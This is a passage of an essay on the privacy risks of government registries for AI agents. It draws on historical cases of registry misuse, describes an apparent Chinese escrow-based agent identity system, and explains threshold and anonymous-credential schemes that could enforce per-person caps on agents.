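Congress made American tax records confidential after the Watergate scandal revealed that officials had used them to harass the administration's enemies. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may share them with another agency only under strict conditions. But in April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed to check immigrants' names and addresses against tax records. The acting head of the IRS resigned in protest (Bramwell, 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*).

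That summer Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked for the records of 1.28 million people, and the IRS handed over more than 47,000. The law requires an agency asking for someone's address to already have an address for that person, so that it can't use the request to find people it hasn't identified. But the IRS's procedure required only that the address field contain a five- or nine-digit number. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times, according to Fortune's *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE approximately 42,695 times* (2026).

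The courts stopped the sharing, but slowly. In *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), a case brought by a taxpayers' nonprofit, a small-business association and two unions, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the new policy in November 2025. An appeals court upheld the decision on 8 September 2026. In a separate case in February 2026, the same appeals court had refused to halt the agreement, after the IRS argued that it would follow the law (Bloomberg Government's *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal* (2026)). ICE already had the addresses by November 2025, and the rulings could not undo that disclosure.

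Automation made sharing on this scale practical. One clerk would need about 60 years to check 1.28 million requests at five minutes each. FedScoop reported that the appeals court criticised the lack of individual reviews. An agent registry would be digital from the start, so it would never have the protection that slow manual handling gave paper files.

This could also undermine a cap. An immigrant who has seen tax records reach ICE has good reason to stay out of a new government database. If she runs her agent without a permit, the count will be wrong, and she will be breaking a law she might otherwise have obeyed.

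### Estonia's bank queries

Estonian officials use a register to ask banks about people's accounts. It replaced an older system for freezing accounts, and on 1 January 2024 every agency with access to the old system automatically got access to the new one, according to Baltic News' *Justice chancellor*. By the end of February 2025, several agencies had made tens of thousands of queries. The Chancellor of Justice of Estonia (2026), an independent official who reviews whether laws and agencies respect the constitution, found that no statute set out the register's rules, that the laws on access were ambiguous, and that oversight was "merely formal".

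The most serious finding was that the Financial Intelligence Unit, which investigates money laundering, had obtained about 2,000 full bank statements, although the law allowed it only basic account information (Via Baltica's *Estonia*). Chancellor Ülle Madise compared reading a statement to surveillance, because it reveals a person's habits, beliefs, whereabouts and social circle (ERR News' *Justice chancellor*).

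The total number of queries makes the affair look larger than it was. Maris Lauri, a member of parliament and former justice minister, explained in ERR News' *Reform MP* that officials who don't know where someone banks may ask eight or nine banks, and that each question about an account counts separately. One person could have more than 60 entries. At 60 entries each, 30,000 queries would concern 500 people. Lauri also said that officials rarely requested full statements. Madise complained about missing legal authority and weak checks, but did not accuse anyone of targeting political opponents.

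The justice minister issued the missing statute within days of her proposal in July 2025. Account holders would also be able to see most queries under a separate plan to connect the register to Estonia's "data tracker". A further bill passed its first reading in the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, in June 2026 (Riigikogu, 2026). It would require tax officials to explain why they couldn't get the data from the taxpayer. It would also require the Financial Intelligence Unit to notify people whose statements it requested, but only after five years and once no legal ground for secrecy remained.

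This happened because the old permissions carried over when engineers replaced one system with another, and no official had to plot it. Estonia's proposed agent code would also be kept in a register that authorities can consult, so before anyone connects to it, the law would need to say who may look up a person's record and how that person finds out.

### Real names and SIM cards

Other registers have produced little benefit relative to the data they collected. From 2007, South Korea made large websites verify users' identities before letting them post, to reduce abuse. The Korea Communications Commission, the regulator, reported that malicious comments fell from 13.9% of the total to 13.0% in the following year. That comparison has no control group, so even this small drop may have had other causes.

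In July 2011 hackers stole data on about 35 million users of the South Korean portal Nate and social network Cyworld, in a country of some 50 million people. Both sites would have held some personal data anyway, but the rule requiring websites to verify users' names gave them a reason to collect more. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule in August 2012. It found that abuse had not clearly fallen, that users had moved to foreign websites, and that people without a Korean registration number, including many foreigners, could not take part.

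Most countries also require people to register the SIM cards in their phones, usually to fight crime. *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016), a report by the mobile operators' trade body, the GSMA, found no empirical evidence that this directly reduces crime. The GSMA's members pay for the checks, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but Mexico's experience supports it. Mexico introduced registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later, after reported extortion calls had risen by 40% in a year. Extortion might have risen faster without the register, and the records may have helped the police with particular cases. Criminals can also avoid being identified by buying a SIM card in someone else's name.

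People could evade a cap on agents in the same ways, by borrowing names and using services abroad. An accountant who wants a fourth agent would probably try less hard to evade the rules than a kidnapper who wants an unregistered SIM, so a cap might work better than SIM registration did. The Korean case is more worrying for websites that would have to distinguish people from agents, because each could end up holding identity data worth stealing.

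### Cars and drones

Few drivers object to number plates. A plate lets a witness report a hit-and-run driver without learning the driver's name, because only the registration authority can match the two. This separation took time to develop in the United States. In 1989 a stalker murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer after a private investigator had obtained her address from California's motor vehicle department, and in 1994 Congress restricted access to such records. Cameras that read plates automatically and at little expense have since made it possible to follow cars across a city, a new use that required no change to the register.

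Singapore uses registration to limit the number of cars. Since 1990, anyone registering a car has had to buy a certificate at auction. Certificates are normally valid for ten years, and the government controls how many it issues. The cap works, partly because a car is hard to hide or copy. Certificates have at times cost more than 100,000 Singapore dollars, which suggests that the wealthiest bidders would get the permits if a government auctioned them for AI agents.

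Drones resemble software agents more closely, because they are cheap and their operator may be out of sight. A US rule called Remote ID requires most drones to broadcast an identifier, their position and their operator's position. Anyone nearby can receive the signal, but the operator's name stays in a government database that the public can't search. The Federal Aviation Administration first proposed sending the data over the internet as well, but dropped the idea.

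A drone user argued that the Remote ID rule amounted to constant, warrantless surveillance. In *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), a federal appeals court upheld the rule, reasoning that people generally can't expect privacy for a drone flown in open air or for their own location while flying it. The court left open later challenges if the government used the data to build records of someone's life.

The ruling would help a government defend a requirement that agents show a permit when they deal with a shop. It gives less support to a central log of those dealings, and hardly any to checks on an agent that sorts letters at home. Drone flights are also usually short, while a personal agent might work all day.

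### Company owners, members and donors

Many countries record who really owns each company, to make money laundering harder. In 2018 the European Union required its members to open these registers to the general public. The EU's Court of Justice annulled that requirement in November 2022, in a case brought against Luxembourg's business register. The court held that public access seriously interfered with owners' privacy and went further than the fight against money laundering required. It also held that authorities could keep their access and that journalists could have a legitimate interest in seeing the data. Estonia limited access to its ownership data to authorised users from 10 July 2026, according to *Change in access to beneficial ownership data from 10 July 2026*, a notice from RIK, the agency that runs the country's business register.

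An agent registry that made owners' names public would probably face the same objection in Europe, and it would be harder to defend. Company owners receive limited liability, so the public has some claim to know who benefits. A person who uses an agent to book a dentist appointment receives no such privilege, and the dentist needs to know only that the agent's permit is valid.

American courts have protected membership lists from the state. In the 1950s, Alabama demanded the names and addresses of all members of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, which refused and was fined $100,000. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the NAACP, citing evidence that publicly identified members had lost jobs and faced threats of violence.

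*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) extended this protection to people who had less evidence that disclosure would endanger them. California had required charities to report their major donors to the attorney general, who said the lists helped catch fraud. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement 6–3 because the state collected names from tens of thousands of charities each year and hardly ever used them to start an investigation. California had also promised to keep the lists confidential, but it mistakenly posted nearly 2,000 of them on its website.

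Both rulings concern people's freedom to associate, so they would apply most directly to records such as a warehouse worker's contacts with her union. *Bonta* also makes it risky for a state to gather such names just because they might be useful later. A registrar enforcing a cap per holder could answer that it constantly uses the link between permits and people. Opponents would reply that it could enforce the cap without knowing people's names.

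### Location records

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court held that when police obtain records of where someone's phone has been, they are carrying out a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. After a robbery in Virginia, police had made Google search for every phone within 150 metres of a credit union around the time of the crime, and obtained three names. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search and that users had chosen to share it with Google. The Court rejected both arguments but left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

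Once records exist, police searches of them can spread quickly. In 2018 Google received 982 geofence warrants, which seek data on the devices present in an area at a given time. In 2020 it received more than 11,000. Police could similarly ask a registrar which agents contacted a newspaper the day before it published a leak.

It is unclear whether *Chatrie* would protect lookup logs. The Court distinguished phone locations from bank records and lists of dialled numbers, which have had less protection. A log of the organisations an agent contacts resembles both phone locations and the less protected records. Before *Chatrie*, De Mello Barreto (2025) applied *Carpenter* to records of AI use in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*. He thought the case for protection was strong because such records are revealing and extensive, but weakest on whether people could avoid creating them, since users typed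 their questions deliberately. A compulsory permit check would remove that weakness, because each dealing would create a record whether or not the person wanted one.

The government could also cite *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Court upheld a law that made banks keep records of their customers' transactions, partly because officials still needed legal process to see them. A law that made shops keep proof of permit checks might survive on the same grounds. But a public registrar that received every lookup would already hold the data, and it is less clear what would stop the police from asking another government agency for it.

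Google has since given its users firmer protection than the ruling did. In July 2025 it moved location histories from its own servers to people's devices, and it says it can no longer answer these warrants. Similarly, a registrar that never receives lookups has no log to hand over, which protects people more than a court requiring a good reason to open one.

### Features that went with abuse

The most harmful registers covered nearly everyone in the group officials were looking for, and people could not safely stay out of them. They recorded a trait that identified the group, such as religion or ethnicity, or could be combined with records that did. The people who kept the registers often helped willingly. Seltzer and Anderson found that career ambition and professional zeal explained more of this cooperation in the twentieth-century cases than ideology or fear. Legal limits were also weak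 when they were needed. The United States suspended them in wartime, the IRS misapplied them, and Estonia had not finished writing them.

Completeness alone does not lead to abuse. Car registers are nearly complete, but they hold little about what people do unless they are combined with cameras. A comprehensive agent registry would be most like the dangerous cases if it stored names and lookups together, and closer to a car register if it stored only permit numbers and expiry dates.

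These cases don't show how likely abuse is. Seltzer and Anderson chose their ten cases because someone had misused the data or tried to, and they warn that the cases may not be representative. Historians have little reason to write about a register of residents that a town used to assign school places and then threw away, so counting only notorious cases makes abuse look more common than it is. Secrecy makes it look less common. The Census Bureau's list of names from 1943, for example, took 64 years to become publicly known.

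## Dividing the register so that no single body can identify people

A registry would be less dangerous if its staff couldn't tell who owned each agent. One way to achieve this is identity escrow, which keeps the record of each agent's owner sealed unless someone meets conditions set in advance by law. A court can still find the owner of an agent that commits fraud. Number plates offer a little of this protection, but the registration authority can still look up the driver, and so can anyone who bribes one of its clerks. A divided register goes further by giving owners' names to one body and agent records to another, so that neither alone can tell who owns an agent.

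### China's national system, step by step

China's national identity system for agents is divided in this way. He and colleagues described it in July 2026, before its planned launch. A retired teacher in Chengdu who wants an agent to sell her old books would go through the first four of these steps, and the fifth would follow only if something went wrong:

1. She opens an app from the State Information Center, a public institution under China's main economic planning agency. The app sends her to the identity service of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The service confirms who she is, partly by checking her face, and does this only once.
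2. The ministry tells the Center that she is a real, verified person and passes on a pairwise pseudonym, an identifier that differs for each organisation. The Center always receives the same one for her, say 83F, while a bank that used the service would receive another. The Center gives her a digital identity without learning her name.
3. She installs a program from the Center on her own computer or phone. Her agent has a private key, which signs its messages and never leaves the agent, and a public key for checking the signatures. The Center registers the public key and issues a credential stating that the agent belongs to a verified person. The national internet registry, CNNIC, gives the agent an address that looks like an email address. For a second agent, she repeats only this step.
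4. When the agent contacts a marketplace that asks for proof, the program creates a fresh proof from the credential for each call. The marketplace checks it and keeps a record, but sees neither her name nor 83F.
5. Suppose a buyer pays for an encyclopaedia that never arrives. A legal authority orders the Center to hand over the pseudonym behind that agent, and then orders the ministry to say whose pseudonym it is.

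Companies follow the same route, except that China's register of organisations takes the ministry's place.

| Who | Holds | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The teacher's name and pseudonym | Any record of her agents |
| State Information Center | Her pseudonym, and the keys and addresses of all her agents | Her name |
| CNNIC | Each agent's address and public key | Any link to a person |
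| Marketplace | The agent's address, a record of each verified call, and whatever the agent told it | Her pseudonym, and her name unless the agent reveals it |
| Authority with both legal orders | Her name and the agent it asked about | Nothing it needs to identify her |

This division protects people well against ordinary leaks. A hacker who copied the Center's database would get a list of agents without people's names. A corrupt official at the ministry could look up the teacher but couldn't find out which agents were hers. If one agency held everything, either the hacker or the official could connect her to her agents.

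However, the protection depends partly on how the service is set up. The ministry's service normally returns a pseudonym, but it can return names to government agencies with special authorisation. The Center uses the anonymous mode. A later government could presumably authorise the Center to receive names, and the teacher might not notice any difference when she registered.

### Launch, take-up and authorship

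He and his colleagues scheduled the public launch for the third quarter of 2026, but it is unclear whether it has happened. They reported that everything worked in internal tests, but gave no figures on agents, owners or traces. They have promised to publish the number of traces if the government allows it, and not to treat a low number as proof of success, since it could mean that hardly anyone uses the system.

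The available figures and reports are not evidence that the system He and colleagues describe is running. According to the ministry's cybersecurity bureau, the ministry's identity service had enrolled 40 million people, about 3% of China's population, and carried out 280 million checks by July 2026. Those figures cover people who prove their identity to apps and public services, not agents. Yicai's *Issuing ID cards to "AI"* (2026) reported that more than 2,000 agents had received identity codes, but under a separate national standard. Securities Times reported that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, opened its own agent identity network for trial use in October.

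Linking an agent to its owner through the system was voluntary in July and still appears to be. Eleven Chinese authorities issued rules on 13 November 2026 that make registering a "distributed digital identity" optional and encourage its use for agents. It isn't clear that these rules cover this system.

A voluntary credential can become hard to refuse. He and colleagues acknowledge that the pressure to register an agent will grow as more services ask for proof. Eight laws, regulations or official documents mentioned the ministry's identity service or encouraged people to use it first during its first year under the current rules. China has also commissioned a compulsory safety standard for agents that serve the public, which would give regulators a legal basis for deciding what may enter the market. The description of the standard in People's Posts and Telecommunications News covers leaks,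 excessive permissions and misused tools, but not registration.

The people who built the system wrote the paper. Its first author, Yifan He, founded and runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it. The other three work for the State Information Center, CNNIC and the body that manages data on organisations. Outsiders can't inspect or reproduce the system, so readers have to take the builders' word for who holds what. The paper discloses all this and includes a long list of weaknesses.

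Yifan He had faced the question of state access before, with RealDID, an identity scheme for people. At its launch, he argued that governments have to authenticate people and that passengers everywhere need a government photo ID to board a plane, according to the South China Morning Post's *Blockchain-managed IDs arrive in China with new government-backed scheme*. The comparison is fair for a single check, but an agent might leave hundreds of records in a day, while a passenger shows her ID only a few times on a journey.

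### What the division does not prevent

The most serious limit is that both agencies belong to the same state. He and colleagues say that Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both. The rules let each agency answer only a valid legal order, but no technical control would block an improper request. If the law allowed it, the authorities could identify the owners of a million agents at once.

Requiring two orders would still hinder an official who acted without permission, because he would have to deceive two agencies and leave a trail at both. It would hinder a government much less if identifying people were its policy, as the US Internal Revenue Service's disclosures to the immigration authorities suggest.

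A second trace would also be easier than the first. The teacher's pseudonym never changes, so once an authority has learned that 83F is her, it needs only one order, because it will recognise her whenever the Center hands over 83F again. Giving her a new pseudonym after each trace would make a second order necessary again, but somebody would have to move her existing agents to the new pseudonym.

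The authorities do not notify the people they trace. He and colleagues say that neither agency knows it has identified a person, so only the legal authority could send a notice. This makes sense for the Center but not for the ministry, which has to look up the teacher's name to answer. The ministry could notify her through its own app, after a delay if necessary, without learning which agent the case was about.

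Auditing is difficult for a related reason. The Center can log which pseudonyms it handed over, and the ministry can log which ones it resolved. An auditor with both logs could also identify people, so nobody may combine them. He and colleagues suggest an oversight body with the power to compare both logs under strict rules, but no such body exists yet.

A weaker audit might not need pseudonyms. If each log listed the number of the legal order and the date, an auditor could match the entries by order number. If the Center's log showed 40 disclosures in March and the ministry's showed 55 for pseudonyms belonging to the Center, someone would have to explain the other 15. The audit would not catch an order that a court should never have granted.

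The Center can see that all the teacher's agents belong to one person, but it would probably also need the services' records of what the agents did to build a full profile of her. Giving each agent a different pseudonym would remove the link, but He and colleagues note that this would complicate tracing and make it harder to revoke all of one person's agents.

The Center can also block those agents without knowing who she is. Authorised government agencies may request a block, and the Center could impose one on its own, although its procedures forbid that. He and his colleagues call this power a "pseudonymous kill switch". They have not settled which agencies may ask, whether a block stops existing agents or only new ones, or how the owner could appeal. An official who disliked a newsletter could therefore have the agent that sent it blocked, and perhaps its owner's other agents too. Escrow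 does almost nothing to prevent this, because the official needs only the sender's email address, not the owner's identity.

Protecting the owner's privacy also makes it harder for an agent's victims to get redress. The buyer of the missing encyclopaedia can't find out whom to sue and has to persuade the authorities to start a trace, which they might not do for such a small loss. The trace may also lead to the wrong person. The system verifies each person once and then lets them add agents freely, so a fraudster could pay a student to pass the face check and then run any number of agents in the student's name.

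### Counting agents under a pseudonym

The Center could use the same pseudonyms to enforce a cap. If the limit were three agents per person, it would only need to count the agents belonging to 83F and refuse a fourth. The teacher couldn't apply again under another pseudonym, because the ministry would recognise her and return the same one. This method wouldn't work if each agent had a separate pseudonym.

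As built, however, the system would count agents inaccurately. Sub-agents can use their parent's key without registering, so one entry may represent fifty active agents. People may also run agents without registering them. Closing the second gap would require compulsory registration, and He and colleagues say they would then have to reassess from scratch when escrow is appropriate.

### Pseudonyms that shops see

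The proposal that Hadfield and colleagues published in August 2026 also uses pairwise pseudonyms, but it would show them to shops. In China the pseudonym passes only between two agencies, and every shop sees the same agent address, which shops can use to match their records. Under the proposal, if each shop receives a different pseudonym, as the word "pairwise" implies, a pharmacy and a bookshop can't use it to match their records, though they could still use a delivery address.

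Hadfield and colleagues suggest that a neutral third-party registry hold sensitive data, including the link between an agent's pseudonym and its owner, in a "data escrow". The registry would disclose some or all of the data only through due process, and only if the agent had caused harm. They think companies could start with existing standards, without a new law or government body.

This proposal would protect people better against companies that pool their records, but perhaps less well against a single court order or break-in. Either could be enough to identify someone, because the proposal doesn't require the escrow holder to divide the data. Hadfield and colleagues also write that shops could trace an agent by sending requests to the registry "as necessary", but they don't specify who decides what is necessary. A registry that depended on fees from shops might interpret the phrase broadly.

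Unlike a ministry, a private escrow holder can fight an order in court and tell the public how many orders it receives. But several private registries could enforce a cap per holder only if they all shared a way of recognising applicants. A government could also combine the two designs, with different pseudonyms for different shops and two separate bodies behind them.

### Requiring several key-holders

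In the Chinese system, officials promise not to open the record improperly. A threshold scheme instead encrypts the record and divides the power to decrypt it among several key-holders, so that a set number of them must cooperate to read it.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to divide a secret among several key-holders. The secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder receives a different point on the line. One point doesn't reveal the secret, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height, but any two points determine the line and therefore the secret. A scheme that requires three holders uses a parabola instead, and one that requires *k* holders uses a curve of degree *k* − 1. More elaborate schemes let the holders decrypt one record together without ever assembling the key, so no one can then open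 another record alone.

Köpsell, Wendolsky and Federrath proposed a design based on this principle in 2006 for anonymous internet use, and He and colleagues consider it the earlier design closest to their own. Key-holders would help the police identify whoever was behind malicious activity, but only the police would learn the person's identity.

The number of holders and how many of them must agree affect both abuse and reliability. Suppose each holder independently has a 20% chance of giving in to an improper request and is unreachable 10% of the time. If there are two holders and both must agree, improper requests succeed 4% of the time and proper ones 81% of the time. If any three of five holders are enough, improper requests succeed about 6% of the time. If four of five must agree, improper requests succeed only 0.7% of the time and proper ones 92% of the time.

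These figures assume that the holders decide independently. If one minister appoints all five and they all give in together, an improper request succeeds 20% of the time, however good the mathematics is. So who the holders are matters more than how many there are. A court, a data protection regulator and a bar association would be better holders than three departments of one ministry.

He and his colleagues accept that threshold schemes resist abuse better than their own design. They object that a whole country would have to manage, replace and recover the keys, that lawful traces would fail if too few holders were available, and that the state would in practice appoint the holders anyway. The first two are engineering problems, and the second seems manageable given the numbers above. The third is a political prediction, probably correct for China but less certain for countries where regulators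 sometimes defy ministers. They also argue that compelling two agencies leaves a paper trail, which a purely cryptographic scheme may not do, but a law could require key-holders to keep records too.

The Center could not switch to a threshold scheme without rebuilding the ministry's identity service. That reason for not using a threshold scheme doesn't apply to a country that hasn't built anything yet.

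### Who is the greater threat?

He and colleagues propose choosing a design mainly by whether private firms or the state pose the greater threat to agents' owners. They favour escrow if the threat is mainly from firms, because it hides names from the firms that would exploit them. If it is mainly from the state, they would let people hold their own credentials and decide each time what to reveal, as in the European Union's digital identity wallet. The choice also depends on how serious the legal consequences of an agent's actions are, and on whether courts can really restrain the authority that traces people. They advise "do not deploy escrow here" where courts can't, but decline to say whether that applies to China.

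The condition about courts is the best part of the test because it rules out escrow where escrow would do the most harm. The main question is less helpful because it allows only one answer per country. The retired teacher may worry mostly about marketplaces that sell her data, while the human rights lawyer next door worries about the police, and an answer that averaged their fears would leave the lawyer exposed to the police.

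The threats from firms and the state also overlap, because police can demand the call records that services keep, just as they demanded location data from Google. The result of the test can also change while the register stays the same. Dutch officials in the 1930s might reasonably have thought their own government harmless, but the records were still there when Germany invaded in 1940. A government that applies the test today should therefore also decide when to delete the link between an agent and its owner, because a court can't order anyone to disclose a deleted record.

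The test is also too lenient on its authors' own design. It rests on proportionality, the legal principle that an intrusion should go no further than its purpose requires. If a threshold scheme would allow the same lawful traces with less risk of abuse, a government that prefers two agencies should show why that scheme isn't feasible.

When people hold their own credentials, a harmful agent can't be traced if its owner reveals nothing. EU rules forbid issuers of credentials in the EU wallet to track how people use them, but He and colleagues point out that, in the current formats, a credential carries the same signature each time its holder shows it. An issuer that obtained a shop's records could recognise the signature. Like the Chinese system, the EU wallet therefore depends on officials obeying a rule that the software doesn't enforce.

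If countries applied the test, agents might not work well across borders. A country with strong courts should refuse to identify owners for a country without strong courts, so a seller in the second country might refuse to deal with agents from the first. He and colleagues present this as a prediction that can be tested against future agreements between countries.

### The case against built-in access

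Some security experts think governments should not build such access at all. *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and twelve other researchers, argues against requiring technology companies to give governments access to encrypted data. It raises three objections: stored access credentials attract attackers, added complexity makes systems more likely to fail, and other governments will follow the precedent.

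Attackers can exploit surveillance tools built for lawful use. In 2004 and 2005, intruders listened to about 100 people, including the Greek prime minister, through wiretapping functions built into Vodafone Greece's network for police use.

He and his colleagues believe that dividing the register answers the first objection, since no single database is worth stealing. This is mostly right for a criminal who breaks into one agency, but a foreign intelligence service might patiently break into both. The Center's half also has some value by itself, because once an agent's actions have revealed its owner, the Center's records would lead to the same person's other agents. The authority that carries out traces is another target, since it keeps both halves for everyone it has identified, and its files grow with every case.

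He and colleagues claim that their design only partly answers the concern about complexity, reasoning that two agencies with separate databases are simpler than a new cryptographic protocol. Threshold schemes are worse in this respect because they add keys that somebody can lose. They concede that their design does not answer the concern about precedent. A government that wanted to watch its critics could cite the Chinese system as proof that national registration of agents is practical and respects privacy, and then leave out the second agency.

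The objections carry somewhat less weight here than in the original debate. Access to encrypted messages exposes everything people wrote, while opening an escrowed record reveals only who owns an agent. A government can also choose not to seek access to encrypted messages, but if nobody can ever identify an agent's owner, the buyer of the encyclopaedia has no remedy. The need for a remedy supports tracing, but it doesn't justify escrow for a registry that only limits the number of agents, since a registrar can count permits without anyone being able to trace their ordinary use.

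### Separated data in European law

The EU's Court of Justice treated strict separation as a safeguard in *La Quadrature du Net* (C-470/21), decided on 30 April 2024. The case concerned a French authority that pursued people suspected of sharing copyrighted films and music online. Copyright holders gave the authority the suspected users' IP addresses, and it asked internet providers for the users' names so that it could send them warnings.

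The Court allowed this on conditions. Providers had to keep names and internet addresses genuinely separate from other data, such as records of where people had been, so that nobody could draw precise conclusions about a person's private life. A public body other than the one seeking the names had to check regularly that the separation worked. At the third stage of its procedure, the authority could refer a person to prosecutors. To connect that person's name with the works they had shared at this stage, it needed approval from a court or an independent body, and the approval could not be entirely automatic.

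A government could cite the ruling to defend a divided agent registry, but opponents could use the Court's conditions to argue against it. One of those conditions is regular outside inspection, which the Chinese system lacks. A log of every organisation an agent contacted would also reveal far more than an internet address, so keeping the owner's name separate from it might not satisfy the Court.

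The ruling also made it easier for governments to use such data. In 2020 the Court had accepted the blanket storage of internet addresses for fighting serious crime and serious threats to public security. By 2024 it accepted such storage for ordinary offences such as sharing a film, because keeping the data separate made the intrusion less serious. Legislators might reason the same way about agents and allow a divided register to be used to identify people over unpaid parking fines.

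### Letting people see who looked

Estonia limits misuse in another way, by showing people who has viewed their records. Its data tracker, available since 2017, lets residents log in to a government website and see which agencies have looked them up. It covers 22 databases, and agencies take part voluntarily. According to the Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026), the government approved a bill in November 2026 that would extend the tracker to about 300 databases, including those of the police and the Internal Security Service. The bill still needs parliament's approval. Justice minister Liisa Pakosta said the tracker had already helped uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack.

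A tracker that shows people each lookup of their records works best against misuse that a divided register might miss, such as a police officer with proper access looking up his former wife. She would know at once that he had no reason to, while an auditor would see a routine query among thousands. A tracker is also compatible with a divided register, because the agency that holds the names can show each person when it revealed their name without knowing anything about their agents.

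It helps only people who check it, and only if every query leaves an entry. It is also weakest where a government has most to hide. Daily Baltic reported that people will be notified of surveillance only after the proceedings have ended. Some delay is reasonable, since a fraudster who knew about a trace would delete the evidence. But unless the law sets a deadline for notice, officials could keep a trace secret indefinitely by never closing the case.

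## Limiting numbers with anonymous permits

A register divided between two agencies still holds everything needed to identify an agent's owner, although the agencies must combine their records to do so. A registrar that only enforces a cap doesn't need that information. It has to check that nobody runs more agents than allowed, and cryptographers developed ways to do this without names long before AI agents existed.

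A translator in a country that allows five agents per person shows her ID once, when she signs up. Her agents then prove every hour that they are within her allowance, but the registrar can't tell that any of them is hers, or even that two of them have the same owner. Cryptographers call this unlinkability, which means that nobody can recognise two uses of a permit as coming from the same holder.

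### Blind signatures

The cryptographer David Chaum introduced blind signatures in 1982, and they are easiest to understand through a paper example. The translator writes a long random number on a slip, seals the slip in an envelope lined with carbon paper, and hands it to the registrar. The registrar checks her ID, notes that she has had one of her five permits, and signs the outside of the envelope. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the slip. When one of her agents later presents the slip, the registrar recognises its signature but has never seen the number, so it can't tell whose envelope the slip came from. The registrar records the number and refuses the slip if it is presented again.

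On a computer, she hides the number by combining it with a second random number, which she removes after the registrar signs. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how the Privacy Pass protocol uses this method to limit visitors' requests to websites without identifying the visitors.

Blind signatures alone could enforce the cap. The registrar can't see the slips it signs, so it can't check a date written on them. Instead, it would use a different signing key for each hour, and a nine o'clock slip would be invalid at ten. To run five agents around the clock, the translator would need 43,800 slips a year. By Cloudflare's measurements, that means about 22 megabytes of data and two minutes of the registrar's computing time. This is manageable but clumsy. If a thief copied the slips in January, the registrar couldn't cancel them without replacing the keys for everyone.

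### Zero-knowledge proofs

Letting the translator's own software make her permits would be simpler, but the software would then have to prove that it had followed the rules. It could do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

A colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look the same to him, and a friend wants to prove to him that their colours differ. He puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and she tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess and would be right about half the time, so her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

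A user can also prove a fact about a number without revealing it. Cloudflare gives the example of a user who has 12 credits and wants to prove only that her balance is positive. She writes 12 in binary as 1100, hides each digit, and proves that every hidden digit is a 0 or a 1 and that together they represent her hidden balance. The translator can likewise prove that a permit's number is within her limit without revealing it.

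### Five permits an hour

*How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) combines these ideas in a scheme that lets a person anonymously prove her right to do something up to *n* times in each period. One of its examples is a computer game whose publisher wants to stop a million people from playing on one licence.

When the translator signs up, her software creates a secret key and a matching public key, *pk*, which the registrar files under her name. It also creates a second secret, the seed *s*, using some randomness from the registrar, though only she learns the seed. The registrar then signs the secret key and the seed without seeing either. She signs up only once, because her software can now make all the permits she will ever need.

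With *n* = 5, she has permits numbered 0 to 4 for each hour *t*. To use permit number *i*, her software first receives a random number *R* from whoever is checking, and replies with three things:

- a serial number, *S* = *F*ₛ(0, *t*, *i*)
- a tag, *E* = *pk* · *F*ₛ(1, *t*, *i*)^*R*
- a zero-knowledge proof that the registrar signed her secrets, that her software used them to compute *S* and *E* correctly, and that *i* is between 0 and 4.

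*F*ₛ is a pseudorandom function. It always gives the same output for the same inputs, but the outputs look random to anyone who doesn't know *s*. Her five serials for nine o'clock therefore seem unrelated to one another, to her serials for ten o'clock, and to her.

At 9.50 she tries to start a sixth agent. She has already used the numbers 0 to 4, and she can't produce a valid proof for 5. She can only repeat a number, say 2, which produces a serial the checker has already seen. The tag is different this time because the checker has sent a new *R*, and the two tags together reveal who she is.

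Small ordinary numbers show how. Say that *pk* is 5 and that *F*ₛ(1, *t*, 2) is 2. If *R* was 3 the first time, the tag was 5 × 2³ = 40. If *R* is 5 the second time, the tag is 5 × 2⁵ = 160. Dividing 160 by 40 gives 4. The two values of *R* differ by 2, so 4 must be the square of the hidden number, which is therefore 2. Dividing 40 by 2³ gives 5, her public key. For any two tags *E* and *E*′ with the same serial, the calculation is:

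*F*ₛ(1, *t*, *i*) = (*E*/*E*′)^(1/(*R* − *R*′)), and then *pk* = *E* / *F*ₛ(1, *t*, *i*)^*R*

One tag alone reveals nothing about the key. A tag of 40 with *R* = 3 would also fit a key of 40 and a hidden number of 1. In the arithmetic that the real scheme uses, every possible key fits a single tag, just as every possible secret fits a single point on Shamir's line.

The registrar can now look up the key and find the translator's name without approval from a court or official. While she stays within the limit, no court or official can identify her this way, even if the registrar and every shop work together.

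An honest person could also repeat a serial by accident. If the translator restores her phone from a backup at 9.30, it may lose its record of which permits it has used. Camenisch and colleagues offer "glitch protection" for this. The registrar would allow a set number of repeats in a period such as a year. It could tell that those repeats came from the same holder, but it would learn her name only if she went over that number. If someone tricked her software into treating two hours as the same one, her legal permits would also have matching serials and reveal her name.

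These guarantees assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. Anyone who solved one of them might be able to forge permits or link them to their holders.

The scheme was also much more practical than a forerunner by Damgård, Dupont and Pedersen (2006), which allowed one use per period. Most of the forerunner's computation was exponentiation, raising very large numbers to very large powers, and each use took at least 1,400 of these operations at a reasonable level of security. Camenisch and colleagues' scheme took 13 for the same task, and 35 when the limit was higher than one.

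### From hourly permits to a count of agents

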